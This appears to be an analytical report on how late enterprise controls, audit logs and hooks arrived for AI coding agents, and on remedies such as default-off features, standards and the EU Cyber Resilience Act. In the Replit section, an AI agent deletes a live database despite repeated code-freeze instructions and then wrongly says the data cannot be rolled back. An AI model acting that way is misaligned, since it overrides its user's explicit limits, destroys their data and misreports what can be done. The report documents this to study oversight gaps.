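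The fix dates don't show how long companies lacked protection, because the entries usually omit when the fault began. A fault might have existed for one day or since the control's release. Ranking vendors by their number of published fixes would also be unfair, because a vendor that lists each fault separately looks worse than one that groups them under "bug fixes", as Anthropic did for version 2.1.165.

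Fixes can also disrupt work that depended on the fault. Ishikawa recommends testing the June versions before deploying them, because commands that used to run might now trigger a prompt or a refusal. If a company delays the update to test it, the rule stays unenforced for longer.

### Time to full coverage

Control lag runs from the day a capability first appears to the day a control for it first takes effect on any surface. A second measure, the time to full coverage, could run from the same day until the control works on every surface where developers can use the capability. If one surface still has no control, the time to full coverage has not ended, just as control lag has not ended for a control that has never shipped.

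Administrators can use Claude Code's MCP denylist to block a server by its web address. Until 4 November 2026, however, such an entry did not block a server that Anthropic provides, even one that connected to the listed address. It also did not block connectors, the outside services linked to a user's Claude account, in cloud sessions or on self-hosted machines.

| Measure for the MCP denylist | End date | Days since MCP appeared in Claude Code |
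|---|---|---|
| Control lag | 17 October 2025 | 212 to 235 |
| Time to full coverage | 4 November 2026 or later | At least 595 to 618 |

Wider coverage took another 383 days and may still be incomplete. Anthropic says the new check works on connectors only when the session receives the connector's own address. Otherwise, an administrator has to block the connector by name. If blocking by name counts as full coverage, the gap may have closed earlier, since the November entry doesn't say when blocking by name began to work.

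The measure can be unfair to a vendor that keeps adding surfaces. A cloud service launched in 2026 could not have had a control in 2025, yet its launch can add months to the total delay. A researcher could remove this problem by measuring the delay separately for each surface, from the day the capability arrived there, and reporting the longest one. The researcher would still have to fix the list of surfaces in advance, because otherwise each new surface could reopen a finished case.

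The appropriate measure also depends on where a company lets its developers use Claude Code. If they can use it only in the terminal, delays in bringing controls to the cloud don't affect them. But a company that allows every surface can't rely on the October 2025 denylist date, because a developer could still reach a blocked service in a cloud session more than a year later.

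## Why do controls arrive late?

Vendors seldom explain why they released a control when they did. OpenAI has published a rule for choosing Codex features, and GitHub has explained why it left its agent-mode policy switched on, but most explanations of the delays are inferred from release dates. The best way to test an explanation is to ask which controls it predicts will come late.

| Explanation | What the dates should show if it is right |
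|---|---|
| Competition | Controls that slow developers down come late at every vendor |
| Customers | Admin controls come soon after a vendor starts selling to organisations |
| Pricing | Controls come on time for the most expensive plan, and late or never for the others |
| Votes | The most popular requests ship first, whether or not they are controls |
| Changing designs | Controls come once a capability leaves preview |
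| Many surfaces | One surface gets a control early, and the others get it one at a time |
| Incidents | Controls cluster in the weeks after a public failure |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The dates best fit the ones about customers and surfaces, though neither explains why some audit logs took so long to arrive. Competition probably matters too, but it would make controls late almost everywhere, and some products launched with good controls.

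### The race to market

In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that insecure software results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad engineering. His explanation of why firms ship first and secure later has six steps:

1. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Developers wrote programs for the PC before the Mac because they expected it to sell better, and those programs then helped it sell.
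2. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy. Competition on price alone would push the price towards zero, so firms need another way to make money.
3. Customers find it costly to switch. In theory, a firm's customers are worth what it would cost them all to leave. If 1,000 customers would each lose $200 by switching, they are worth about $200,000 to the firm.
4. These effects together tend to leave one dominant firm, so it is extremely important to enter the market early.
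5. The firm also has to attract outside developers, whose programs make its platform useful. Compulsory security makes their work harder and the platform less attractive to them.
6. The firm therefore releases the product with weak security and improves it later. Anderson sums up the approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it rational in many such markets.

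Coding agents meet some of these conditions. A popular agent attracts people who write plugins and MCP servers, and their work attracts more users. Approval prompts and allowlists slow down the developers vendors want to win over.

Other conditions fit less well. An agent uses computing time for every request, so the cost of serving one more customer is not close to zero. Replit's platform lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In June 2025, it began charging by the amount of computing used, with simple requests starting at $0.06, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs.

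Switching vendors is also fairly easy. OpenAI designed Codex to work with hooks from existing Claude Code plugins, and GitHub gave its marketplace allowlist the same name as Anthropic's. Anderson expected challengers to reuse products that others had built for the leading firm in this way. Easy switching weakens the case for rushing, because a vendor gains less from being first and a customer that needs a missing control can leave.

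OpenAI and GitHub launched well-protected cloud agents in May 2025, which is the best evidence against the idea that controls arrive late simply because vendors are racing each other. Within weeks, OpenAI let individual subscribers lift its agent's internet block, apparently to remove an obstacle for users. But if competition can explain both the restriction and its removal, neither event is a strong test of that idea.

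Another part of Anderson's paper fits the evidence better. When buyers can't judge quality, sellers have little reason to provide it. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market, and the price falls to $1,000.

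A company choosing a coding agent can easily check whether it has hooks, but is less likely to test what happens when a hook crashes. A vendor may therefore gain more customers by adding a control than by making it reliable. Anthropic took fifteen months to let companies block an action when a hook fails, which is consistent with this explanation. Hooks had to exist before anyone could fix how they failed, but that doesn't explain such a long delay.

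All of this remains inference. A vendor that postponed a control to beat a rival would have little reason to announce it.

### Who was paying

A developer can install an agent in minutes, while a large company may take months to approve one. If vendors build mainly for the customers they already have, admin controls are likely to arrive after organisations start buying.

Claude Code partly fits this prediction. Anthropic added it to business plans on 20 August 2025, about six months after the first preview. The MCP allowlist arrived 58 days after that date, and the ability to deliver settings from Anthropic's server arrived 114 days after it. Both controls came more than 200 days after the preview. Developers at some companies were probably using Claude Code before August, so the delay since the preview still matters for those companies. The shorter delays after August suggest that Anthropic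 moved faster once it was selling the product to businesses.

However, the same customers waited 356 days for transcripts of Claude Code sessions. OpenAI had sold ChatGPT Enterprise since 2023 and still took about seven months to add Codex usage logs. GitHub also had business customers before it had agents. It shipped an off switch for its cloud agent at or very near launch, but took up to 214 days to ship one for agent mode. Having organisations as customers may prompt developers to build a basic switch, but it has not been enough to get a detailed record of what agents did.

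Vendors also reserve some controls for their more expensive plans. Cursor offers audit logs only on its Enterprise plan. It also limits cloud delivery of hooks to that plan, according to *How to Get Audit Logs on Cursor Teams Without Upgrading to Enterprise*, on the personal blog CodeNote. A company on the cheaper Teams plan can still use hooks, but has to install the files on its machines itself. OpenAI's cheaper Business plan also lacks audit logs for Codex. GitHub includes Copilot audit logs starting with its Business plan, which costs $19 a month according to CodeNote.

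Anderson explains this kind of pricing with a passage that the French economist Jules Dupuit wrote about railways in 1849. Some companies ran third-class carriages without roofs, although a roof would have cost little. Dupuit argued that they left the roofs off to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third.

A vendor can reserve audit logs for a paid plan. Hobbyists will hardly miss them, but a bank may need them and will pay for the plan that includes them. Cost could also be part of the reason, since the vendor has to store the records and help customers use them.

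Pricing limits who gets a control, but it explains poorly when the control first appears. A vendor can't charge for a premium audit log until it has built one, so the prospect of revenue should make it hurry. Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's Enterprise customers, who paid for the top plan, waited for their records.

A company on a cheaper plan, though, can't use a control that is sold only as part of a more expensive one. Cursor's audit log isn't available to Teams customers, so for them the lag has not ended. A researcher should therefore record when a control reached each plan, as well as when it first appeared. Teams customers lose less than you would expect from the price difference, because Cursor's log leaves out prompts and commands. CodeNote points out that a Teams customer can record both by building a log from hooks.

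### Whether votes speed up delivery

OpenAI ranks feature requests for Codex by their upvotes on GitHub and closes those that get too few, according to *Codex features are prioritized by votes in GitHub issues tab*. Releases in early 2026 roughly fit this rule. Plan mode, in which the agent proposes work without carrying it out, had 407 votes and shipped shortly before 16 February. Hooks had the most votes among the requests still open, and the first hook that could block a command shipped in March.

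But the totals can't show that votes speed up delivery, because a request collects votes for as long as it stays open, and a high total may result from a long wait. GitHub numbers issues in the order people file them. The hooks request is number 2109, while a request for remote development in the desktop app is number 10450, so it was much newer, yet it already ranked fourth with 141 votes. A fairer test would count each request's votes 30 days after it opened and compare them with the remaining wait. It would also have to include requests that OpenAI fulfilled before they could appear on a list of open ones.

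The voting method may delay admin controls, because an administrator responsible for 5,000 developers has one vote, the same as a hobbyist. None of the ten most popular open requests was for an audit log or a company-wide policy. The clearest request for a control, a way to keep Codex away from sensitive files, came third. A request to customise the colour theme came fifth with 95 votes, and one for a sound when a task ends came seventh with 82.

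Large customers can ask their account managers for features instead of posting public requests, as Anthropic's customers did to get server-delivered settings. Customers may therefore want a feature that nobody has publicly requested, and a vendor that relied only on public votes would hear little about what administrators need.

### Changing designs and extra surfaces

Controls may also arrive late because they depend on the design of the tools they govern. A company's rule against shell commands has to identify the tool that runs them, and a log needs a field for each detail it records. If the vendor later splits that tool in two, the rule may cover only one of them. The vendor can avoid this problem by waiting until the design settles before adding controls.

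Cursor's audit log depends closely on the product it records. It has separate event types for Cursor's cloud agents, for Grok Bot and for Cursor's code-hosting service, Origin. CodeNote counted 19 event types in an earlier version of the log, and the current version has about a hundred. When Cursor adds a field, it doesn't fill it in for older events, so an investigator who searches by that field will miss them.

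Changing designs can justify some delay for a well-organised log, but they can't easily justify a year without any central record. If changing designs were the main cause, controls should arrive when a capability leaves preview. Cowork left preview in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't provide the first transcripts until nearly four months later. Some records also don't need a settled design. GitHub gave developers a detailed session log months before administrators had any company-wide record, and Elastic logged Cursor's actions with a short script.

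Each extra surface adds work because the software that checks an action often has to run wherever the agent does. A vendor with six surfaces and ten controls has up to sixty combinations to build and test, and a seventh surface adds up to ten more. In Cursor, for example, an MCP allowlist rule can apply to agents on the developer's machine, in the cloud or both. Cursor's audit log records changes to an automation that a team shares in the cloud, but not when the automation runs.

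Copilot's MCP allowlist reached different editors in stages, as predicted. But the number of surfaces a tool runs on better explains why a rollout takes a long time to finish than why it starts late. Claude Code began only in the terminal, yet its administrators still waited 212 to 235 days for an MCP allowlist.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. After nine days of work, Replit's AI agent deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr says held 1,206 records of executives and almost 1,200 company profiles. In an 18 July post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the deletion had happened the day before. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page gives the date as 18 July.

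Replit used the same database for testing and for live data, so a command the agent ran during development reached the real records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. These were only instructions to the model, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze in Replit's software. The agent then told Lemkin he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway.

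On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback and a planning mode. The table measures time from the deletion on 17 July, not from the agent's release, so its figures are not control lags.

| Protection | Date | Days after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases, beta, new apps only | 21 July 2025 | 4 |
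| Improved rollback | By 29 July 2025 | At most 12 |
| Agent can consult Replit's documentation, including on recovery | By 1 August 2025 | At most 15 |
| Planning mode | 5 September 2025 | 50 |
| Replit shuts down old databases shared between copied apps | 8 June 2026 | 326 |
| Scheduled daily backups of live databases | 4 September 2026 | 414 |

The two protections from 2026 may be unrelated to the incident. Replit announced the agent's access to the documentation on 1 August, although a company post on 29 July had already described an improvement. Replit announced planning mode in its changelog (Replit, 2025) and the backups, which customers have to turn on, in *September 4, 2026* (Replit, 2026).

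The separate databases took longer to reach older apps. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user was puzzled to find a database full of live data labeled as a development database. A reply explained that only the label had changed so far and that Replit was still working on moving existing apps. Replit's *December 05, 2025* (2025) describes a later upgrade that changed where development databases run. Anyone who mistook that upgrade for the separation would date this protection more than four months late.

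Replit now prevents the agent from changing a live database directly, but when the owner publishes an update, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has renamed a table, the owner has to confirm the rename, or Replit drops the table's data. Replit warns the owner about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so this protection relies on the owner reading the warning.

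Planning mode is weaker than a code freeze. It lets a user discuss ideas without changing the project, but only while the user stays in that mode. SaaStr doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### Whether the incident brought the protections forward

Replit was already working on separate databases before the deletion. In the forum thread *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a user asked for an automatic split between test and live versions of an app, and others described their workarounds. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, someone replied that a Replit employee was testing such a split and linked to her post on X. The number in the link encodes the posting date, 2 July 2025, which was 15 days before the deletion. Someone later wrote in the first thread that the test would run for about another week.

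Masad said his staff worked through the weekend to start the rollout, and The Stack reported that the beta opened that Monday. The incident therefore seems to have sped up the launch, but probably only by days or weeks, because Replit had already built much of what it released.

The effect on planning mode is harder to judge. Anthropic had added a plan mode to Claude Code in June 2025, according to the software company Tessl, so Replit had a rival's example to follow in any case. Masad said Replit was "actively working on" its version but did not say when the work began.

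An incident might lead a vendor to put more total effort into controls, or only to release one control ahead of others. To tell which happened at Replit, a researcher would need to know what it postponed. Replit kept releasing new features, since it released a tool for queuing requests to the agent on 22 July, one day after the separate databases. The researcher could count the controls unrelated to databases that Replit released in the six months before July and the six months after. A drop would suggest that the incident mostly changed the order in which Replit released controls.

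The dates suggest that Replit concentrated on the failure that had just embarrassed it. Within four days, it gave customers separate databases, which would have prevented the deletion. It took more than a year to add scheduled backups, which protect against many other kinds of loss, although it already offered rollback.

### Microsoft's security logs

An incident can widen access to an existing control, as happened at Microsoft in 2023. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged sign-in tokens to read email at about 25 organisations. The attack began on 15 May and Microsoft identified it on 16 June, according to Redmond Magazine's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023).

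The US State Department, one of the victims, detected the intrusion through a log event called `MailItemsAccessed`, as The Hacker News (2023) reported. Microsoft included this event only in the Premium version of its audit service, Purview Audit. Victims on the Standard version would not have had the record that alerted the State Department.

On 19 July, 33 days after identifying the attack, Microsoft announced that Standard customers would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also extended the default time it kept their records from 90 to 180 days. The rollout began in September. The free logs had reached all US federal agencies by 24 February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Expands Free Logging Capabilities for all U.S. Federal Agencies* (2024).

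Microsoft's announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, doesn't mention the breach. Microsoft cited the growing threat from foreign states and its work with customers and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's director said the agency and Microsoft had worked together "for over a year", so their discussions began before the attack. Judging only from the timing, the breach probably made it harder for Microsoft to keep charging for these logs.

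Much of the work was done before the incident, as it was with Replit's separate databases. This may be why both companies could respond within weeks. A coding-agent vendor that had never built an audit log would probably need longer, no matter how embarrassing the incident was.

Since the breach, Microsoft has continued to charge more for better records. It keeps Premium customers' logs for a year by default, with an option to extend this to ten years, and gives those customers faster access to the data.

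## What would close the gap?

Delay in shipping a control does the most harm when developers can already use the feature it governs. Vendors could avoid much of this harm by keeping each new feature off at companies until an administrator approves it, even if they built controls no faster. Other remedies would push vendors to build controls sooner or help companies manage without them. They differ in how much delay they would remove, what they cost and who could impose them.

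### When the vendor adds a fourth feature

OpenAI's example of a company policy for Codex turns off three features by name: the built-in browser pane, the agent's use of a browser, and its use of the whole computer. Codex allows any feature that the policy doesn't name.

Suppose a company with 500 developers adopts this policy, and OpenAI later lets Codex operate a phone plugged into a developer's laptop. The administrator notices the new feature after 20 days and takes another 10 to decide what to do.

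| Event | If Codex allows unknown features | If Codex refuses unknown features |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | All 500 developers can use it | Nobody can use it |
| Day 30, administrator judges it too risky | Blocked after 30 days of exposure | Stays off, with no exposure |
| Day 30, administrator judges it safe | Nothing changes | Turned on after a 30-day wait |

Blocking a feature until an administrator has noticed and assessed it removes the exposure during that time. It would also keep vendors from shipping the off switch late. Codex can block phone control only if that feature can be separated from the rest of the product, so OpenAI would have to build the switch before launch.

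Refusal would not make finer controls or records arrive sooner. A company that kept Cowork off until Anthropic provided transcripts still waited about six months for them, avoiding unrecorded use by going without the agent. Refusal would also not help when an approved feature later becomes more powerful, as Claude Code's plugins did.

Parts of Codex already block anything an administrator hasn't listed. An administrator can list the permitted approval modes, so if OpenAI added a new mode, Codex would presumably block it wherever such a list was in place. An MCP list that is present but empty turns off every server. OpenAI already gives Codex features names that administrators can use in a policy, so a setting that blocks every unlisted feature looks like a modest addition.

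Claude Code mostly makes features available unless someone disables them. Many of the switches in Anthropic's settings list have names that begin with "disable", including those for background agents, workflows and auto mode. Channels are an exception, because business customers have to turn them on.

### What refusal costs developers

If phone control would have saved each of the 500 developers six minutes per working day, the company would lose 1,050 hours over a 30-day wait (about 21 working days). Most new features are probably harmless, so the company would repeatedly lose time like this to avoid a few bad ones.

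Developers may also get around the refusal by using a personal account, where the company has even less control. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar point about consumer products, arguing that people will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure way of giving an agent access is also the easy way.

A company that refused every new feature would also miss new protections, such as Claude Code's sandbox, which was new in October 2025. A vendor could limit refusal to features that let the agent reach something new or act with fewer approvals. But the vendor would then decide which features qualify, and it has a commercial interest in calling them minor.

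Another compromise is for the vendor to keep a feature off for 30 days and then turn it on unless the administrator objects, much as GitHub gave four weeks' notice before it changed its policy on new models. This would limit how long developers wait, but it wouldn't protect a company where nobody reads the notices, or one that needs a control the vendor takes six months to build.

A vendor could let each customer choose to block new features until their controls ship, instead of blocking them by default for everyone. Companies that want new features immediately would still get them, and a bank could wait. Any vendor could do this alone, and a few large customers could probably persuade one to. This would probably remove more delay for the effort than any other available remedy. It might also speed up other controls, because vendors would have a reason to build the ones large customers are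 waiting for before they turn a feature on.

### Rules for releasing a feature

A vendor could promise not to make an agent or a major feature generally available until it has an off switch, a record of its actions for administrators, and a hook event that can block those actions. Several past launches would have broken this rule.

| Launch | What was missing | Days until the vendor added it |
|---|---|---|
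| Copilot agent mode, general rollout, 3 April 2025 | Off switch tied to the company's account | Up to 214 |
| Claude Code, general availability, 22 May 2025 | Blocking hook | 39 |
| Codex, general availability, 6 October 2025 | Generally available blocking hook | 220 |
| Cowork, general availability, 9 April 2026 | Transcripts of sessions on users' computers | 124 |

The rule would have removed these delays by either bringing the control forward or holding back the launch. Holding back the launch might not have protected anyone, though, because developers could have kept using the preview. Anyone could install Claude Code during its 87-day preview. A vendor could also leave a product in preview for a year to avoid the rule.

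Covering previews therefore requires a second promise, that every new feature will start switched off for company-managed accounts. GitHub has come closest, with its cloud agent and the preview of agent mode, but the opt-in for agent mode apparently ended with the preview.

None of the vendors appears to have publicly committed to either rule. They have followed the rules in particular cases, such as GitHub's cloud agent and the hooks that Anthropic released alongside MCP forms, but customers can't rely on them to do so for the next feature. If a vendor published a commitment, customers could at least tell when the vendor had broken it.

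Vendors could also publish a table showing which controls work on which surfaces. In November 2025, for example, such a table would have shown administrators the gap in Copilot's MCP registry for Visual Studio. Microsoft already publishes part of this information in its list of VS Code policies, which gives the first version that supports each policy.

A company could use the table to see which surfaces to keep switched off, though the table would not make any control arrive sooner. A table maintained by hand could easily become outdated. A vendor could instead run automatic tests that attempt a forbidden action on each surface before every release, and publish the results. Even several dozen tests would be little work for a company that releases software several times a week.

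### A common format for agent records

A company that uses three coding agents may receive telemetry with different names for the same thing. One agent might record a deleted file under `tool_name` and another under `command`, so an investigator would need a separate search for each. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are meant to standardize these names. They define operations for starting an agent, planning, and running a tool, and they also cover calls to MCP servers.

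The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Their official status was "Development", and in May the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for making them stable.

One version replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the company that supplies the model, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name would find nothing in newer records. To avoid breaking such searches, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has existing tools keep sending the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. As a result, two agents can both follow the conventions and still use different names.

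Vendors would still have to write the code that sends records under the standard names, and Wang notes that capturing prompts and outputs remains optional. Even if the conventions had been finished in 2025, Anthropic would still have needed to collect Cowork's transcripts. The conventions would mainly save work for customers who combine records from several products.

AI agents may also reduce the work vendors have to do themselves. Engineers who add telemetry to an AI framework have to find where to attach it, match the framework's operations to the standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents do much of this work and engineers review the plan and the code. If that approach works well, the effort involved will be a weaker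 justification for a year's delay.

### Writing a policy once

Company rules have no common format either. Suppose an administrator wants to keep every agent away from files that hold passwords. Anthropic's sample settings for Claude Code deny `./.env` and `./.env.*`, while OpenAI's sample for Codex denies `/**/*.env`. In the project folder, `.env.local` matches only Anthropic's patterns, while `config/live.env` matches only OpenAI's. An administrator could write equivalent rules for both products, but someone who copied the samples would leave a gap in each.

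NIST mentions one possible solution, the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification. It standardises how a product checks with a separate service whether a particular user or agent may take a particular action. The company would write its rule once, in that service, and every product would check there before acting.

Companies can use AuthZEN before coding agents adopt it by writing a blocking hook that passes each proposed action to an AuthZEN service and returns its answer. They would still need a hook for each agent, and whether a failed hook blocks the action or lets it through would depend on the agent.

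### Giving agents their own identities

An agent on a laptop usually works through the developer's account, so other systems can't tell its actions from the developer's. A submission to NIST published by the OpenID Foundation (2026) compares this to giving another person your password.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. A service would check the identity and the evidence each time the agent attempted a critical operation. If someone had altered the agent, the check would fail, and the company could cut off that agent without locking out the developer.

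NIST is working on guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In February 2026, NCCoE published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask companies what a demonstration should cover. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In the listing for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), NIST still described the demonstration as planned. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), NCCoE was still inviting comments and had not yet published a draft project description.

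NIST has finished some related work. On 15 September, it published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, it published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Competition between the many other organisations writing AI standards may be less of a problem than it looks. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compares two of the main internet standards bodies and finds less direct duplication than one might expect.

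Unfinished standards are only a partial excuse for late controls. NIST notes that existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, already let companies issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It also says that early users of agents have put features and quick results ahead of security. That criticism is about how organisations deploy agents, not when vendors release controls, but a vendor has less reason to hurry if its customers don't insist on controls before they start using agents.

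### Contracts and CISA's guidance

A large customer could use its contract to require an off switch on the day a feature reaches its accounts, a record of the agent's actions within 60 days, and a partial refund if the vendor misses either deadline. These terms would cost the vendor little if it already planned to build the controls. A company with 20 developers lacks that bargaining power, but it would benefit if the vendor released the controls to everyone instead of reserving them for its most expensive plan.

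Governments are among the largest customers. NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST frameworks often influence procurement standards. Government buyers could therefore turn NIST's recommendations into requirements, but only after NIST writes them.

CISA, which had worked with Microsoft on its security logs, has addressed the price of logs more directly than their timing. In its 2023 secure-by-design guidance, it advised software makers to provide high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. In May 2024 it launched the Secure by Design Pledge, asking companies to show within a year that customers could gather more evidence of intrusions. Microsoft and Google were among the signers.

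Both are voluntary. If Cursor and OpenAI followed the 2023 advice, they would offer audit logs on their cheaper business plans as well as on Enterprise. Customers on those plans would get the logs almost immediately, since the logs already exist. They still wouldn't get records that a vendor hasn't built, such as a log of the commands that Cursor's coding agent runs.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

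The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes security a legal condition for selling software and connected devices in the EU. Two of its requirements bear directly on late controls:

- A product must come with a secure default configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product.
- A product must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and must let the user opt out.

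Both apply where the manufacturer, based on its own risk assessment, finds them relevant to the product. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The requirements on defaults and records start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

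The Act probably covers coding agents that run on a developer's machine, such as Claude Code's terminal program or Cursor's editor, because they are software products that connect to a network. Publishing the source code doesn't exempt a vendor that supplies the program as part of its business. The Act also covers the vendor's own remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so it probably covers some of the servers behind these programs. An agent that people use only through a website is more likely to fall outside the Act as an online service.

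Products already on the market in December 2027 have to meet the requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. This exemption may not last long for coding agents. A bug fix would not normally count as a substantial modification, but a feature that lets the agent control a phone might, because it creates new risks.

The Act also limits how far a vendor can use a "preview" label to avoid compliance. A company may release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice that it doesn't comply. A year-long preview with millions of users would be hard to defend under those conditions.

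It is less clear how much the Act would help administrators. "Secure by default" could mean that an agent asks the developer before it runs a command, which gives the employer no say. The required record could be a file on the developer's laptop, and the right to opt out might let the developer turn off recording. Regulators and technical standards will have to settle these questions. For products it covers, the Act could eliminate the delay for basic protections, and it is the only remedy here backed by large fines. But it is a year away and doesn't clearly require the controls that have taken longest to ship, such as central transcripts and hooks that developers can't remove.

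### Updating later

Companies can reduce their exposure without waiting for vendors or regulators, for example by delaying updates. Claude Code has a "stable" channel that is typically about a week behind the newest release and skips versions with major faults.

However, a fixed delay doesn't shorten the gap between a feature and its control, because both arrive late. Suppose a feature ships on 1 March and its off switch on 20 March:

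| How the company updates | Feature arrives | Switch arrives | Days without the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 March | 20 March | 19 |
| Always one week behind | 8 March | 27 March | 19 |
| Keeps the old version until the switch ships | 20 March | 20 March | 0 |

The week's delay still gives an administrator time to notice that the switch is missing and set a maximum version. But if the control takes six months to ship, going without security fixes for that long would probably be more dangerous than the feature.

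Version limits also don't cover features that a vendor runs or turns on remotely. A cloud agent changes whenever the vendor updates it, and a vendor can turn on a feature in a program that developers installed weeks ago.

### Isolating the agent

A company can limit what an agent can damage, regardless of which features the vendor adds. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container. If the container holds only the password for `orders-test`, the agent can't delete real orders from `orders-live`, even if the model makes a mistake and no hook catches it.

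Codex supports a version of this approach. An administrator can let the agent write files on the company's development servers but only read files on laptops. However, Codex identifies each machine by its name, and OpenAI warns administrators not to treat the name as proof of the machine's identity. A developer who can rename her laptop might get the looser rules meant for the servers.

Companies can also buy isolation separately from the agent. For example, Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

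Isolation makes an agent somewhat less convenient for developers because it can no longer use everything on their machines. Isolation also can't prevent the agent from doing harm with the access it still has. An agent that can change a project's code can add a security hole to it, and one that can reach a hosted MCP server can misuse whatever that server offers.

### Keeping an independent record

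A company can collect its own records through hooks, telemetry or a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, but each method has gaps. Wang notes that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it would capture a request to the model but not the agent deleting a file on the developer's laptop. Hooks can record the deletion, but only on surfaces where they run. For Codex, OpenAI suggests setting the telemetry destination through managed defaults, but developers can generally change such defaults during a session.

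None of these records is complete if developers can sign in with personal accounts. In Claude Code, a company can require everyone on its machines to sign in to its own organisation, which also blocks sessions that use an API key. The restriction doesn't apply to laptops the company doesn't manage, or to sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The company has to control those cloud accounts separately.
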